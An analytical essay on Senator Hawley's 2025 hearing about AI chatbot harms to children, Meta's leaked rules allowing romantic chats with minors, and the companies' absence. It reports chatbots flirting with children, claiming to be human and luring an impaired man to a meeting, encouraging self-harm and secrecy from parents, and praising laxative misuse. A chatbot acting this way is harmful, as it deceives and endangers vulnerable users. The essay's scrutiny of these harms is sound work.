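# Josh Hawley's case against AI chatbot companies and their absence from the September 2025 Senate hearing

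## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the investigation they started

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Its senior Democrat is Dick Durbin of Illinois, a former chair of the full Judiciary Committee. On 16 September 2025 the subcommittee held a hearing on the harm that AI chatbots do to children. Hawley opened it by accusing the companies behind the chatbots of causing that harm for profit. He said he had invited the companies and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone, but they had stayed away "because they don't want any accountability."

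Five witnesses testified. Three were parents: Megan Garcia of Florida, Matthew Raine of California and a Texas mother who appeared under the name Jane Doe. Garcia's son Sewell and Raine's son Adam had died by suicide, and Doe's son was living in a residential treatment centre. Garcia and Doe were suing the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and Raine was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The other two were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists seven senators as present. Six belonged to the eleven-member subcommittee: the Republicans Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt, and the Democrats Durbin, Amy Klobuchar and Richard Blumenthal.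 The seventh, Vermont Democrat Peter Welch, sits only on the full committee.

A leaked document had led Hawley to spend the month before the hearing investigating Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, although none of the three families was suing the company.

### What the standards allowed

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages. The standards applied to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and to the chatbots on its three platforms. Some of those chatbots are AI companions, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

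Meta's standards set out which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's products. People who train a chatbot judge large numbers of sample replies, and the model learns to produce more of what they approve, so they need shared rules to judge consistently. The technology site TechCrunch explained in *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* that the standards did this largely by example, giving a sample prompt, then acceptable and unacceptable replies, then the reasoning. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the document, wrote that, according to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

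The sentence that drew the most attention, which Hawley later read aloud at the hearing, allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." In one sample prompt, a user mentioned still being in high school, and the acceptable reply declared love and described physical embraces. In another example, Horwitz reported, the user was an eight-year-old with no shirt on, and the standards let the chatbot call every inch of the child "a masterpiece – a treasure I cherish deeply."

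The rules did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 "in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable" and from describing sexual actions to a child during role play. The drafters had therefore prohibited explicit sex but permitted romantic talk and lavish praise of a young child's body. The child's age in the example is also odd, since Meta offers these products only to users aged 13 and over. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed Meta on that point in a letter of 8 September 2025, arguing that the company claimed to keep children off its platforms, yet its rules repeatedly covered chatbots talking to them.

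The standards also included a caveat that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Such a rulebook sets the limit of what reviewers should let through, and Meta may well have wanted its chatbots to stay short of that limit. But the caveat did not prohibit anything the standards allowed, so a contractor who looked up the reply to the eight-year-old would have found it listed as acceptable.

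Besides the provisions on children, the rules let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people", despite a general ban on hate speech, and write a false story about a living British royal's health if it added a disclaimer. It could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had no rule requiring accuracy. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Douek said the law had not yet settled what follows from that difference, but that morally and technically it was "clearly a different question."

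Reuters published a second article by Horwitz the same day, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which had the persona of a young woman, flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, insisted that it was real and gave him a New York address. He fell on his way to meet it and died three days later. The standards did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both Reuters articles, which were part of the work that won the 2026 prize for beat reporting.

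### A rule, a model and a child

The leaked document is very good evidence that Meta had a rule permitting certain replies, since Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It does not prove that Meta trained a model to give those replies or that a child ever received one. Public argument about the leak has tended to treat these three claims as the same.

The leaked standards support only an inference about how Meta's models were trained. The people who built and trained the models used the standards, so the permission for romantic conversations with children could have shaped what the models learned. However, the excerpts that Reuters published contain no training data and no instruction to seek out such conversations. The permission may also have had little effect if reviewers rarely saw such cases or a separate filter blocked the replies before they reached anyone.

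Other sources give some evidence of what children received from Meta's chatbots. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a months-long test in which people posing as 13- to 17-year-olds held hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, some of which turned sexual. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, a Meta spokesperson called the test "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days. Meta offered the figure, one response in 5,000, as reassurance, and it does suggest that such replies were rare. But in giving it, Meta also acknowledged that some users under 18 had received sexual content. Without the total number of responses, nobody outside Meta can turn that rate into a number of children. The figure also doesn't measure how often the chatbots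 gave the "romantic or sensual" replies covered by the leaked rule, because those need not count as sexual content.

The best-documented case involves an adult user, Wongbandue. His family gave Reuters the transcript, which shows the chatbot behaving in ways the standards did not prohibit. No comparable transcript of a real child's conversation with a Meta chatbot came with the leak.

### Meta's explanation

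Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He said Meta had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters sent its questions in early August, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the deleted material "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualises children. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced this prohibition inconsistently, apparently conceding that some chatbots had broken it.

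The correction left in place other passages that Reuters had flagged, including the provisions on false information and on romantic role play with adults. Meta did not comment on the race and royal examples and declined to share the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

Stone could have meant two things by "erroneous". If he meant that the rule was a bad one and conflicted with what Meta told the public, nothing in the record contradicts him. If he meant that the passages got in by accident, the claim is much harder to accept, because the document records the approval of legal, policy and engineering staff. TechCrunch published a version of Meta's reply that leans towards accident, in which erroneous "notes and annotations were added to the underlying document". That could be true, because an approval recorded for 200 pages does not show that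 the chief ethicist or anybody else read each example, and someone could have added notes after the sign-off.

Several facts count against it. The line about "romantic or sensual" conversations reads as a general rule, and the sample replies apply it. The limits around it set a cut-off at 13 and treat sexual acts separately, which suggests that people deliberately decided where the boundary should go. Meta also had a recent reason to review the standards. *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) noted that Meta changed its chatbots' behaviour after the Wall Street Journal's April report, which had described staff in several departments raising concerns. On 29 April, Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about a decision to loosen the chatbots' content guidelines (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). But the passages stayed in the standards until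 a reporter asked about them more than three months later.

In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general had obtained in a lawsuit against the company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quoted a March 2024 exchange in which two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. If they described the work correctly, Meta was planning romantic chatbots for minors well before the idea appeared in the leaked document. But the state's lawyers chose the messages, a selection Stone called "cherry-picking", and none of those cited came from Zuckerberg. According to a February 2024 message, he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. The standards drew roughly the same line, barring explicit talk but allowing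 romance. On the present evidence, it is more likely that people at Meta chose this policy and the company later disowned it. Also in January 2026, Meta said that it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

### Hawley's letter of 15 August

Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the day after the Reuters report. He announced that the subcommittee would investigate whether the company's generative AI exposed children to "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms" and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards (Hawley, 2025). He also asked who had approved the rules, how long they had been in force and what Meta had done to stop the conduct.

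The two questions require different evidence. Proving criminal harm requires evidence of what chatbots did to actual children, which a rulebook cannot provide. The leaked rules are more relevant to whether Meta misled the public, because Stone had just said that Meta's policies prohibited what its standards permitted. An investigator would need to compare Meta's public assurances with the internal rules in force at the time. According to the case briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), New Mexico had already sued Meta on a related theory in December 2023, alleging deceptive statements and design choices that exposed children to sexual exploitation, and had won a judgment worth $942 million by August 2026.

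Hawley asked for five groups of records:

1. every draft, edited copy and final version of the standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after them;
2. a list of the products they governed, together with enforcement manuals, the specifications of safety filters, guidelines for evaluators, and the controls meant to protect minors;
3. safety reviews, incident logs and similar files that mentioned minors, sexual or romantic role play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, along with anything prepared for senior leadership on those risks;
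4. drafts and statements to users, advertisers, app stores, regulators and Congress about minors' safety and the limits on medical advice;
5. documents showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products.

The version history Hawley requested would show whether the passages on children were in the text that Meta's staff approved or were added later, which is the central question in the dispute over whether they were "erroneous". Evaluator guidelines and filter specifications would help establish whether the permission was applied to the models, and incident logs would help establish whether children encountered the behavior it allowed. Hawley also told Meta to preserve all of this material immediately, including chat messages, texts and anything on personal devices that employees used for company business.

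The letter's one concrete example involves an eight-year-old. Hawley wrote that the rules "purportedly" let a chatbot call such a child's body "a work of art" and praise every inch of it as "a masterpiece—a treasure I cherish deeply." *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) shows that both phrases come from the same sample reply to an eight-year-old, although Horwitz's Reuters article quotes the first without giving the child's age. Hawley marked his omission with dots, so the quotation is fair. He left out the limit for children under 13 and the "ideal or even preferable" caveat, but neither would have made that reply unacceptable.

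The headline of *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), a press release from the Office of Senator Hawley, accused Meta of "Training its AI Chatbots to Target Children", an accusation his letter does not make. The standards were a guide for training, so that word has some basis, but nothing in the published excerpts supports "Target". They cover how a chatbot may answer a child, not whether it should seek children out.

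Other senators also wrote to Meta. A letter of 19 August, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), included a question about how long the company thought users under 18 should spend with its chatbots. As chairman of the subcommittee, Hawley could back his questions with an investigation, but his letter requested documents and, unlike a subpoena, did not legally require Meta to provide them. He gave the company until 19 September, three days after the hearing, to respond.

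## Hawley's argument that the companies knowingly harm children for profit

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley said in his opening statement that the companies "know exactly what is going on" and design their products to hold children's attention regardless of the effect on them. He said they do this "for one reason only", profit. He asked what the companies were doing about the suicides and answered, "Nothing. Not a thing." In his closing remarks, he said they "cannot be trusted with this power."

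Hawley's argument depends mainly on the companies' knowledge of the harm. He accused the whole industry of knowing that its chatbots harm children and continuing to sell them because it was profitable. This is a far more serious charge than carelessness, since a company that doesn't realise its chatbot is dangerous might fix the problem with better testing.

### The harm and how many children it reaches

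The parents supplied the evidence of harm. Jane Doe testified that her teenage son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he had lost 20 pounds, withdrawn from his family and begun to injure himself. She later found messages in which a chatbot had introduced the idea of self-harm and discouraged him from telling his parents. Another message described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Garcia said that chatbots on the same app had drawn her 14-year-old son Sewell into sexual role play and had posed as licensed psychotherapists. Raine said that ChatGPT first helped 16-year-old Adam with homework, then discussed suicide with him for months. When Adam thought of leaving a sign for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to.

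The parents gave these accounts under oath after reading the messages, and the messages are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote. It is harder to show that they caused what followed. Doe had some evidence of this, because her son first harmed himself at the same time as the messages about self-harm. Raine said he believed Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently, but nobody can test that.

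Three cases also cannot show how common such harm is. Hawley said it was happening to "millions of other Americans". Two days after the hearing, he wrote in a letter to Zuckerberg that "More than seventy percent of American children are now using AI chatbots" (Hawley, 2025). The closest match to that figure comes from a national survey by Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and over half used one regularly (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

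Hawley's sentence differs from that finding in several ways. The survey covered teenagers, but Hawley wrote "children", which includes toddlers and primary school pupils. He wrote that they "are now using" chatbots, but the 72% includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. He also referred to chatbots in general rather than AI companions, though this matters little because Torney cited separate research in which seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots. The claim would have been about right if Hawley had written "teens", as other senators did in the August letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. The error may have started at the hearing, where Torney's spoken statement rounded the figure up to "three in four teens", and he said "three in four children" when Durbin asked him to repeat it.

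Even the correct figure measures only use, so it doesn't show that 72% of teenagers, or millions of them, have suffered anything like what the parents described. Prinstein, the psychologist on the panel, told Britt that the long-term effects still needed much more research because the technology was so new.

### What the Meta whistleblowers knew

Hawley relied on two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, to show that the companies know about the harm. They had testified a week earlier before a different subcommittee, chaired by Blackburn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the record of that hearing, shows that they spoke mainly about virtual reality headsets, which they had studied at Meta until Sattizahn left in 2024 and Savage in 2023.

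Sattizahn described interviewing a family in Germany. A boy said that while his younger brother, aged about eight or nine, was using a Meta headset, someone had sexually propositioned him and asked for nude photographs. Sattizahn testified that Meta then told the researchers to delete their notes and recordings. He said company lawyers had told him dozens of times that such data was too risky to hold, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm. Savage had proposed a study of users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company later cancelled it without explanation.

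Meta disputed their account. According to *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), a spokesperson said privacy law required the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent, and Stone pointed to almost 180 approved studies of safety and well-being. Sattizahn answered that the German interviewers had recorded nothing that identified the younger boy and that his mother had consented. He added that the whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies Stone cited. The number of studies is also a weak reply to the complaint that lawyers altered the findings.

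None of this was about chatbots, though. Klobuchar noted that both researchers had left before Meta's current push into generative AI, and Sattizahn said he had never worked directly on the chatbot team. When she asked whether Meta had been aware that romantic conversations could harm children, he said yes, but his reason was that Meta had spent years trying to attract young users to all its products. That gives Meta a motive for allowing the conversations but doesn't show what anyone knew about their effects. When Hawley asked whether the leaked chatbot rules surprised them, both witnesses said no, which shows what they thought of their former employer.

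Their evidence could still reasonably be applied to Meta's chatbots. Savage called Meta's approach to virtual reality "emblematic" of its approach to safety everywhere, and Sattizahn wrote that the company's divisions share staff, systems and a strategy set from the top. If the same managers and lawyers oversaw the chatbots, they probably treated awkward findings the same way. That was a good reason to investigate, but Hawley presented this inference as an established fact.

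The argument is weaker still for companies other than Meta, because Sattizahn, Hawley's best witness on suppressed research, indicated that as far as he knew only Meta suppressed it. When California senator Adam Schiff asked whether other technology companies behaved like this, Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony and knew people from Google, replied that "this is pure Meta".

Better evidence about Meta's chatbots appeared four months after the hearing, in messages that a New Mexico court made public. Reuters reported that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots with the personas of minors. Antigone Davis, its global safety head, agreed with him. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard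 for parental controls" but that managers of the AI division had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The message about Zuckerberg is second-hand, but the others show that at least some of Meta's leaders knew of a risk to teenagers by early 2024. The state's later victory at trial adds little evidence about the chatbots, because its briefing on *State of New Mexico v. Meta* concerns the company's social platforms and does not mention them.

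Nothing similar has emerged about OpenAI or Character.AI. Raine testified that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat its competitors. Garcia quoted a founder of Character.AI as saying he had wanted to launch as fast as he could. If both are right, the companies rushed too much to look properly for dangers, which is different from finding them and hiding them. Torney (2025) conceded in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that researchers, parents and legislators "cannot see the internal data" that would prove what a company knew.

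### Design for engagement and intent to harm

Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI were the most systematic evidence before Hawley's subcommittee. Its researchers, working with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, used accounts for fictitious teenagers to raise subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where their messages clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described a month of severe dieting, Meta AI recommended a list of weight-loss influencers. It also brought up suicide again in later conversations without prompting. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and, Torney said, confirmed many of the results.

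The testers deliberately put warning signs into their messages, so the one-in-five figure measures how well Meta AI handled a crisis and can't be used to estimate how many children have been harmed. It is good evidence that the safeguards failed. But a safeguard can fail because a company put engagement first, because it tested too little, or because the technical problem is hard, and the test results would look much the same in each case.

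Near the end of the hearing, Hawley described "a deliberate strategy" to "farm engagement", said that none of this was happening by accident, and asked Torney whether it was "a design". Torney said yes and added that teenagers were especially vulnerable. The question was leading and combined several claims, so the answer is less informative than it sounds. Blumenthal had earlier asked more openly whether a product that encourages self-harm does so "on purpose". Torney replied that the guardrails did not work, and that a tendency to sympathise and agree with users was a "fatal flaw" when such subjects came up.

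Prinstein and Torney both gave another explanation, based on how developers make chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, including forums where people encourage self-injury and explain how to hide it from parents. The people who later rate its sample replies often prefer the agreeable ones. The chatbot may therefore agree with a despairing teenager, in language learned from those forums, although nobody at the company asked it to. Torney added in written testimony that safeguards weaken in long conversations because the safety instructions get pushed out of the model's working memory.

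This explanation does not clear the companies, because they choose the training data and which behaviour to reward. Torney later wrote that developers could remove harmful material from the data, and that a model trained to keep people talking will go on talking about suicide. Prinstein also thought the forum material helped "to fuel more engagement". Both witnesses could consistently believe that the companies designed their chatbots for engagement but did not plan the worst replies that resulted.

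Much therefore depends on which kind of fault Hawley was alleging. A company intends a harm if it aims at the harm or uses it as a means to something else. It is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason. It is negligent if it fails to take the care a reasonable company would take, even if it never noticed the risk.

Nothing in the testimony shows that any company wanted children to injure themselves. Recklessness best describes Meta's conduct on self-harm, given the staff warnings about teenagers and its response to Common Sense Media's tests. Common Sense Media sent Meta its findings two business days before publishing them in August 2025, and Torney said only the company's crisis communications team got in touch. Intent is more plausible for romantic and sexual conversation, because that can itself hold a teenager's attention. Garcia said companies allow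 it for this reason, and Meta employees had written in 2024 of building romance chatbots that minors could use.

Whether OpenAI was reckless or negligent depends on what its staff knew about the shortened testing that Raine alleged. If they knew the tests were inadequate and released the model anyway, that was reckless. Raine also pointed out that ChatGPT would refuse to continue some politically sensitive conversations. This suggests that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about suicide too, though blocking a subject entirely is easier than recognising a teenager in distress and responding well.

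Profit is a plausible motive but unlikely to be the only one. Sattizahn testified that product teams on Facebook's online marketplace had rejected simple safety measures because they might reduce engagement, on which staff bonuses depended. That is direct evidence of a financial incentive against safety, though it comes from a part of Meta that doesn't run the chatbots. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting about the chatbots, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the policy around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He may have believed in those principles, or he may have thought they would sound better than revenue. The profit motive also doesn't explain why companies differ. Torney rated Google, OpenAI and Snap highly for cooperating with his organisation's safety assessments and put Meta and Character.AI near the bottom, though all five want to make money.

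### "The same policy"

Hawley extended his argument from Meta to the industry in a single exchange. He read the leaked Meta rule on romantic conversations and suggested to Garcia and Doe that this had happened to their sons. "I realize this a different company," he said, "but it's the same policy. Fair enough?" The record shows only Garcia replying, "That is correct."

Garcia could testify to what Character.AI's chatbots had sent to Sewell, and she attached examples to her written statement, but she did not claim to have seen the company's rules. Similar messages can come from different policies. Meta had a document that permitted romantic talk with children. Character.AI might have had a similar document, or it might have banned such talk and enforced the ban badly, or never written a rule. Any of these would reflect badly on the company, but only written permission would make it "the same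 policy".

To show that, an investigator would need Character.AI's internal rules and filter settings from the period when the two boys were using the app, the same kind of records Hawley had requested from Meta in August. Evidence that managers had seen sexual conversations with minors and decided not to intervene would be nearly as useful. Torney told Hawley that Meta's policy "and policies like it" explained his test results, but he did not produce another company's policy.

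Hawley sought more evidence two days after the hearing. The CADE Project's *Senate expands AI chatbot probe* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI as the companies that received document requests on 18 September. In the annex to his letter to Meta, Hawley asked for any research on children that the company had suppressed or abandoned, an account of how it had weighed features that increase engagement against the safety risks, and the number of hours under-18s spent on its platform, with late-night use counted separately. These requests are sensible and cover most of what his argument was missing. At the hearing he had spoken as though he already had the answers. The letter is slightly more careful in one place, where he wrote that this "appears to be" a business model that sacrifices children for engagement.

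### What the companies changed

By the day of the hearing, the companies were no longer doing "nothing". Meta had deleted the passages on romantic role play with children, and at the end of August it announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. Character.AI had introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024 and weekly activity reports for parents the following March. Both measures came too late to protect Sewell or Doe's son, and after Garcia had sued the company.

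In an announcement on the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages, give minors a more restricted version and try to contact the parents of a child who was thinking of suicide. Hawley held up the document, read out one of ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine and said, "That's the company that today says, 'Ah, don't worry, we're going to do better.'"

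He had good reason to be sceptical, because a promise protects nobody until the company keeps it, and the timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to pressure. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described changes of this kind as a possible attempt to head off federal regulation, and noted that OpenAI's followed a family's lawsuit. But Torney, Hawley's own witness, was more generous in written testimony, calling OpenAI's plan for reaching families in a crisis "an important first step" and crediting companies other than Meta with "at least good faith efforts" to build safeguards.

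The evidence would have better supported Hawley if he had said that the companies were doing nothing that worked, at least in Meta's case. Torney's researchers tested Meta AI again on 12 September, two weeks after the company announced its changes. Using a test account, they hinted at misusing laxatives to lose weight and said they were recommending them to friends, and Meta AI replied that it was nice to share the tip. Torney told the senators that his team had obtained harmful replies as recently as the night before. These were selected failures, and Torney gave no new success rate to compare with the original one in five, so Meta AI may have improved somewhat, but it had clearly not been fixed.

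The larger changes concerned whether minors could use the products at all. On 28 October The Washington Times (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI and xAI's Grok still accepted users over 13. The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters by late November. OpenAI had already released parental controls for ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions. For Character.AI and Meta's companions, these changes mostly met Garcia's request that minors be kept off chatbots altogether.

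Whether these limits work depends on how well a company can tell a child from an adult. Torney wrote in October 2025 that his organisation had tested age checks that determined children could get round "in minutes", and that companies would not disclose how often this happened. Testing also carries some risk for outsiders such as Common Sense Media, which technically breaks the rules of nearly every platform it assesses. OpenAI's policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Meta's terms forbid users to override its safety filters.

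Hawley concluded that nobody should take the companies' assurances on trust, and this secrecy supports him better than some of his premises do. Meta had said its chatbots were fixed when they were not, and the other companies had withheld the figures anyone would need to check their assurances. That was enough to support his conclusion without proof that every company knowingly harms children.

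## The companies that did not appear, and what their absence shows

No technology company testified at the hearing on 16 September. Hawley held this against the companies, telling the audience that they "don't want any part of this conversation." How much their absence shows depends on which companies he had invited and why they declined, and there is little public evidence on either point.

### The invitations

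In the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, Hawley named only Zuckerberg as someone he had invited. Otherwise he spoke only of "the companies" and, near the end, of "Meta and other corporate executives". He never said he had invited OpenAI or Character.AI, although the three parents beside him were suing them.

The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley's office wrote in a press release, *ICYMI* (2025), that Zuckerberg had "turned down the opportunity to testify". The release did not mention anyone else refusing.

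Three press reports add little confirmation that other companies declined, because all three probably rely on Hawley's account. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Hawley's statement that he had invited several technology companies, including Meta. Tech Policy Press also cited Hawley when it reported that executives from Meta and other companies had declined. Harrison Dupré, in *Parents Of Kids Allegedly Killed and Harmed by AI Give Emotional Testimony*, credited the same information to "the lawmakers", but Hawley is the only senator in the printed record who mentions having invited anyone.

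The companies also gave reporters no reason for staying away, and they neither confirmed nor disputed that they had been invited. In a statement carried in Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025), Character.AI expressed sympathy for the families and said it had given Judiciary Committee senators "requested information" earlier that year. It did not say which senators had asked or what it had sent them. Meta declined to comment to Axios. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR that they were working to make their chatbots safer.

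Hawley had been more open about an earlier invitation to Zuckerberg. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, told Hawley's subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. The next day he wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to testify under oath at a follow-up hearing, and his office published the letter in *'We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth'* (2025). In it, Hawley listed the allegations, gave the title of the planned hearing and offered to find a convenient date. No comparable letter for the September hearing seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice Zuckerberg had or what terms Hawley offered. The day before that hearing, a preview by Tech Policy Press (2025) still listed industry representatives among the likely witnesses.

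Zuckerberg's refusal is reasonably well supported, since Hawley described it specifically, his office repeated it in writing, and Meta does not appear to have denied it. For OpenAI and Character.AI, the only evidence is Hawley's general statement about "the companies", which is probably true but doesn't establish who at either company received an invitation or how they answered.

### Why the companies may have stayed away

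Hawley said the companies stayed away to avoid accountability. Later in the hearing he challenged their executives to "sit where these brave parents are sitting" and defend their products under oath. The oath mattered because a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime. A spokesman can also ignore emailed questions, but senators can press a witness who avoids answering.

Some of what the parents described fits his explanation. Garcia testified that she could not read her son's last messages because Character.AI had called them confidential trade secrets. According to Harrison Dupré, the company had also declined to share information publicly about its safety testing. A company this protective of its records would probably not want to answer questions on camera for two hours.

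The companies may also have stayed away because of pending lawsuits, though none of them gave this reason. Garcia and Doe were suing Character.AI, its founders and Google, and Raine was suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. A federal judge had refused in May to dismiss Garcia's case. On the morning of the hearing, news broke that another family was suing Character.AI over the death of a 13-year-old girl. Most defence lawyers would advise a client not to testify in these circumstances, because anything an executive said under oath about the products could become evidence in the lawsuits, and no judge would be there to limit the questions.

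OpenAI could have faced awkward questions at the hearing. According to AEI, a think tank, the company's formal answer to the Raine lawsuit disputed what caused Adam's death, cited problems he already had, and said ChatGPT had directed him to loved ones, crisis hotlines and other help more than 100 times. Lawyers can argue this in a court filing, but an executive who said it a few seats from Adam's father would have done OpenAI great damage, even if every word were accurate.

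The lawsuits explain Meta's absence less well, since the families were not suing it. New Mexico was, but Zuckerberg had testified voluntarily before the full Judiciary Committee in January 2024, only weeks after the state filed its case. He may not have wanted to testify again, since Robison and Confino (2024) wrote that the executives at that hearing "went through the wringer". Meta also had three days left to answer Hawley's August letter and may have preferred to reply in writing first, though both of these explanations are guesses too.

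If the companies stayed away on their lawyers' advice, they were still avoiding sworn questions, and Hawley could still be right to say so. But he also used their absence to support his larger accusation that they knew they were harming children. It is very weak evidence for that, because lawyers would have given the same advice to a company that sincerely believed its chatbot was safe.

The lack of a written reply is harder to excuse. Hawley kept the record open for 14 days after the hearing, so a company could have offered a statement that its lawyers had checked. The printed appendix lists three submissions, all from Hawley: two statements by individuals and a survey about AI. A company may have offered something that no senator submitted. Still, the companies sent their sympathies to reporters but left Torney's test results unanswered in the hearing record, where senators would later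 look for a reply.

### What a subpoena would have changed

An invitation to testify has no legal force, so Zuckerberg was free to decline without giving a reason. A document request such as Hawley's August letter doesn't compel an answer either, although lying in response to a congressional investigation may be a crime. A subpoena orders a person to testify or hand over records. If the person refuses, the Senate can vote to seek prosecution for contempt of Congress, or ask a federal court to order compliance.

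The Senate's standing rules let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, and each committee decides how its members may use that power. In the Judiciary Committee, a chair has generally needed either the agreement of the senior member of the other party or a committee vote, so Hawley probably could not have subpoenaed Zuckerberg on his own. But Republicans had a majority on both the subcommittee and the full committee, and Durbin, the senior Democrat on both, said of himself and Hawley, "We're working on this together." It is unknown whether Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the full committee, would have supported a subpoena.

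Blackburn was the only senator to mention a subpoena at the hearing. She read out her office phone number twice, told Meta's leaders that her staff were waiting for their call, and said that if they were "too chicken" to call, "maybe we'll subpoena you". The audience applauded. Hawley spoke next and invited the executives again, but did not take up her threat.

Durbin did not mention the companies' absence. He had arrived late from a vote and spent much of his opening statement on the case for letting victims sue. His silence does not show indifference. At the Wynn-Williams hearing in April, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript, a senator who was apparently Durbin complained that Facebook had once "flatly declined to appear" before a subcommittee he chaired.

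When Durbin chaired the full committee in January 2024, it questioned five chief executives about the sexual exploitation of children online. They were Zuckerberg, Shou Chew of TikTok, Evan Spiegel of Snap, Linda Yaccarino of X and Jason Citron of Discord (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, 2024, *Transcript*). Durbin said that only Zuckerberg and Chew had come voluntarily. The other three came after the committee subpoenaed them.

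Days before Hawley's hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they built, tested, made money from and safeguarded their products. The companies were legally required to answer. They included Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. So when Hawley said the companies wanted no accountability, they already had to account for their chatbots to a regulator. But the commission usually keeps the answers confidential and publishes at most a report based on them, which would not give the parents the public answers Hawley was demanding.

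### Grassley's bargain

In May 2026 Grassley invited Zuckerberg, Spiegel, Chew and Google's Sundar Pichai to testify on 23 June about children's safety on social media. In the hearing's title, he asked whether this was the industry's "Big Tobacco Moment". Reuters headlined its report *Tech CEOs summoned to US Capitol for June hearing* (2026), but Grassley had invited rather than summoned them, and Roll Call (2026) reported in mid-May that none of the four had yet committed to come.

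Zuckerberg and Pichai seem to have avoided the hearing planned for 23 June. On 25 June, the Washington Examiner's *Tech CEOs reportedly spared from Senate hearing on child safety* relayed a Politico report, based on five sources, that the White House had helped them. Grassley had reportedly agreed to hear lower-level executives instead, in return for the Trump administration's support for his bills against online child exploitation and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images of a victim.

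If the report is right, Grassley gave up two chief executives' testimony in exchange for help with legislation, even though he chaired the full committee and was much better placed than Hawley to obtain subpoenas. That may have been sensible if he wanted the bills to pass. It would also mean that a company's absence from a hearing can reflect the chairman's decision as well as its own. Nothing suggests that Hawley made such a deal in 2025, and his public anger at Zuckerberg makes one unlikely.

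### The letters of 18 September

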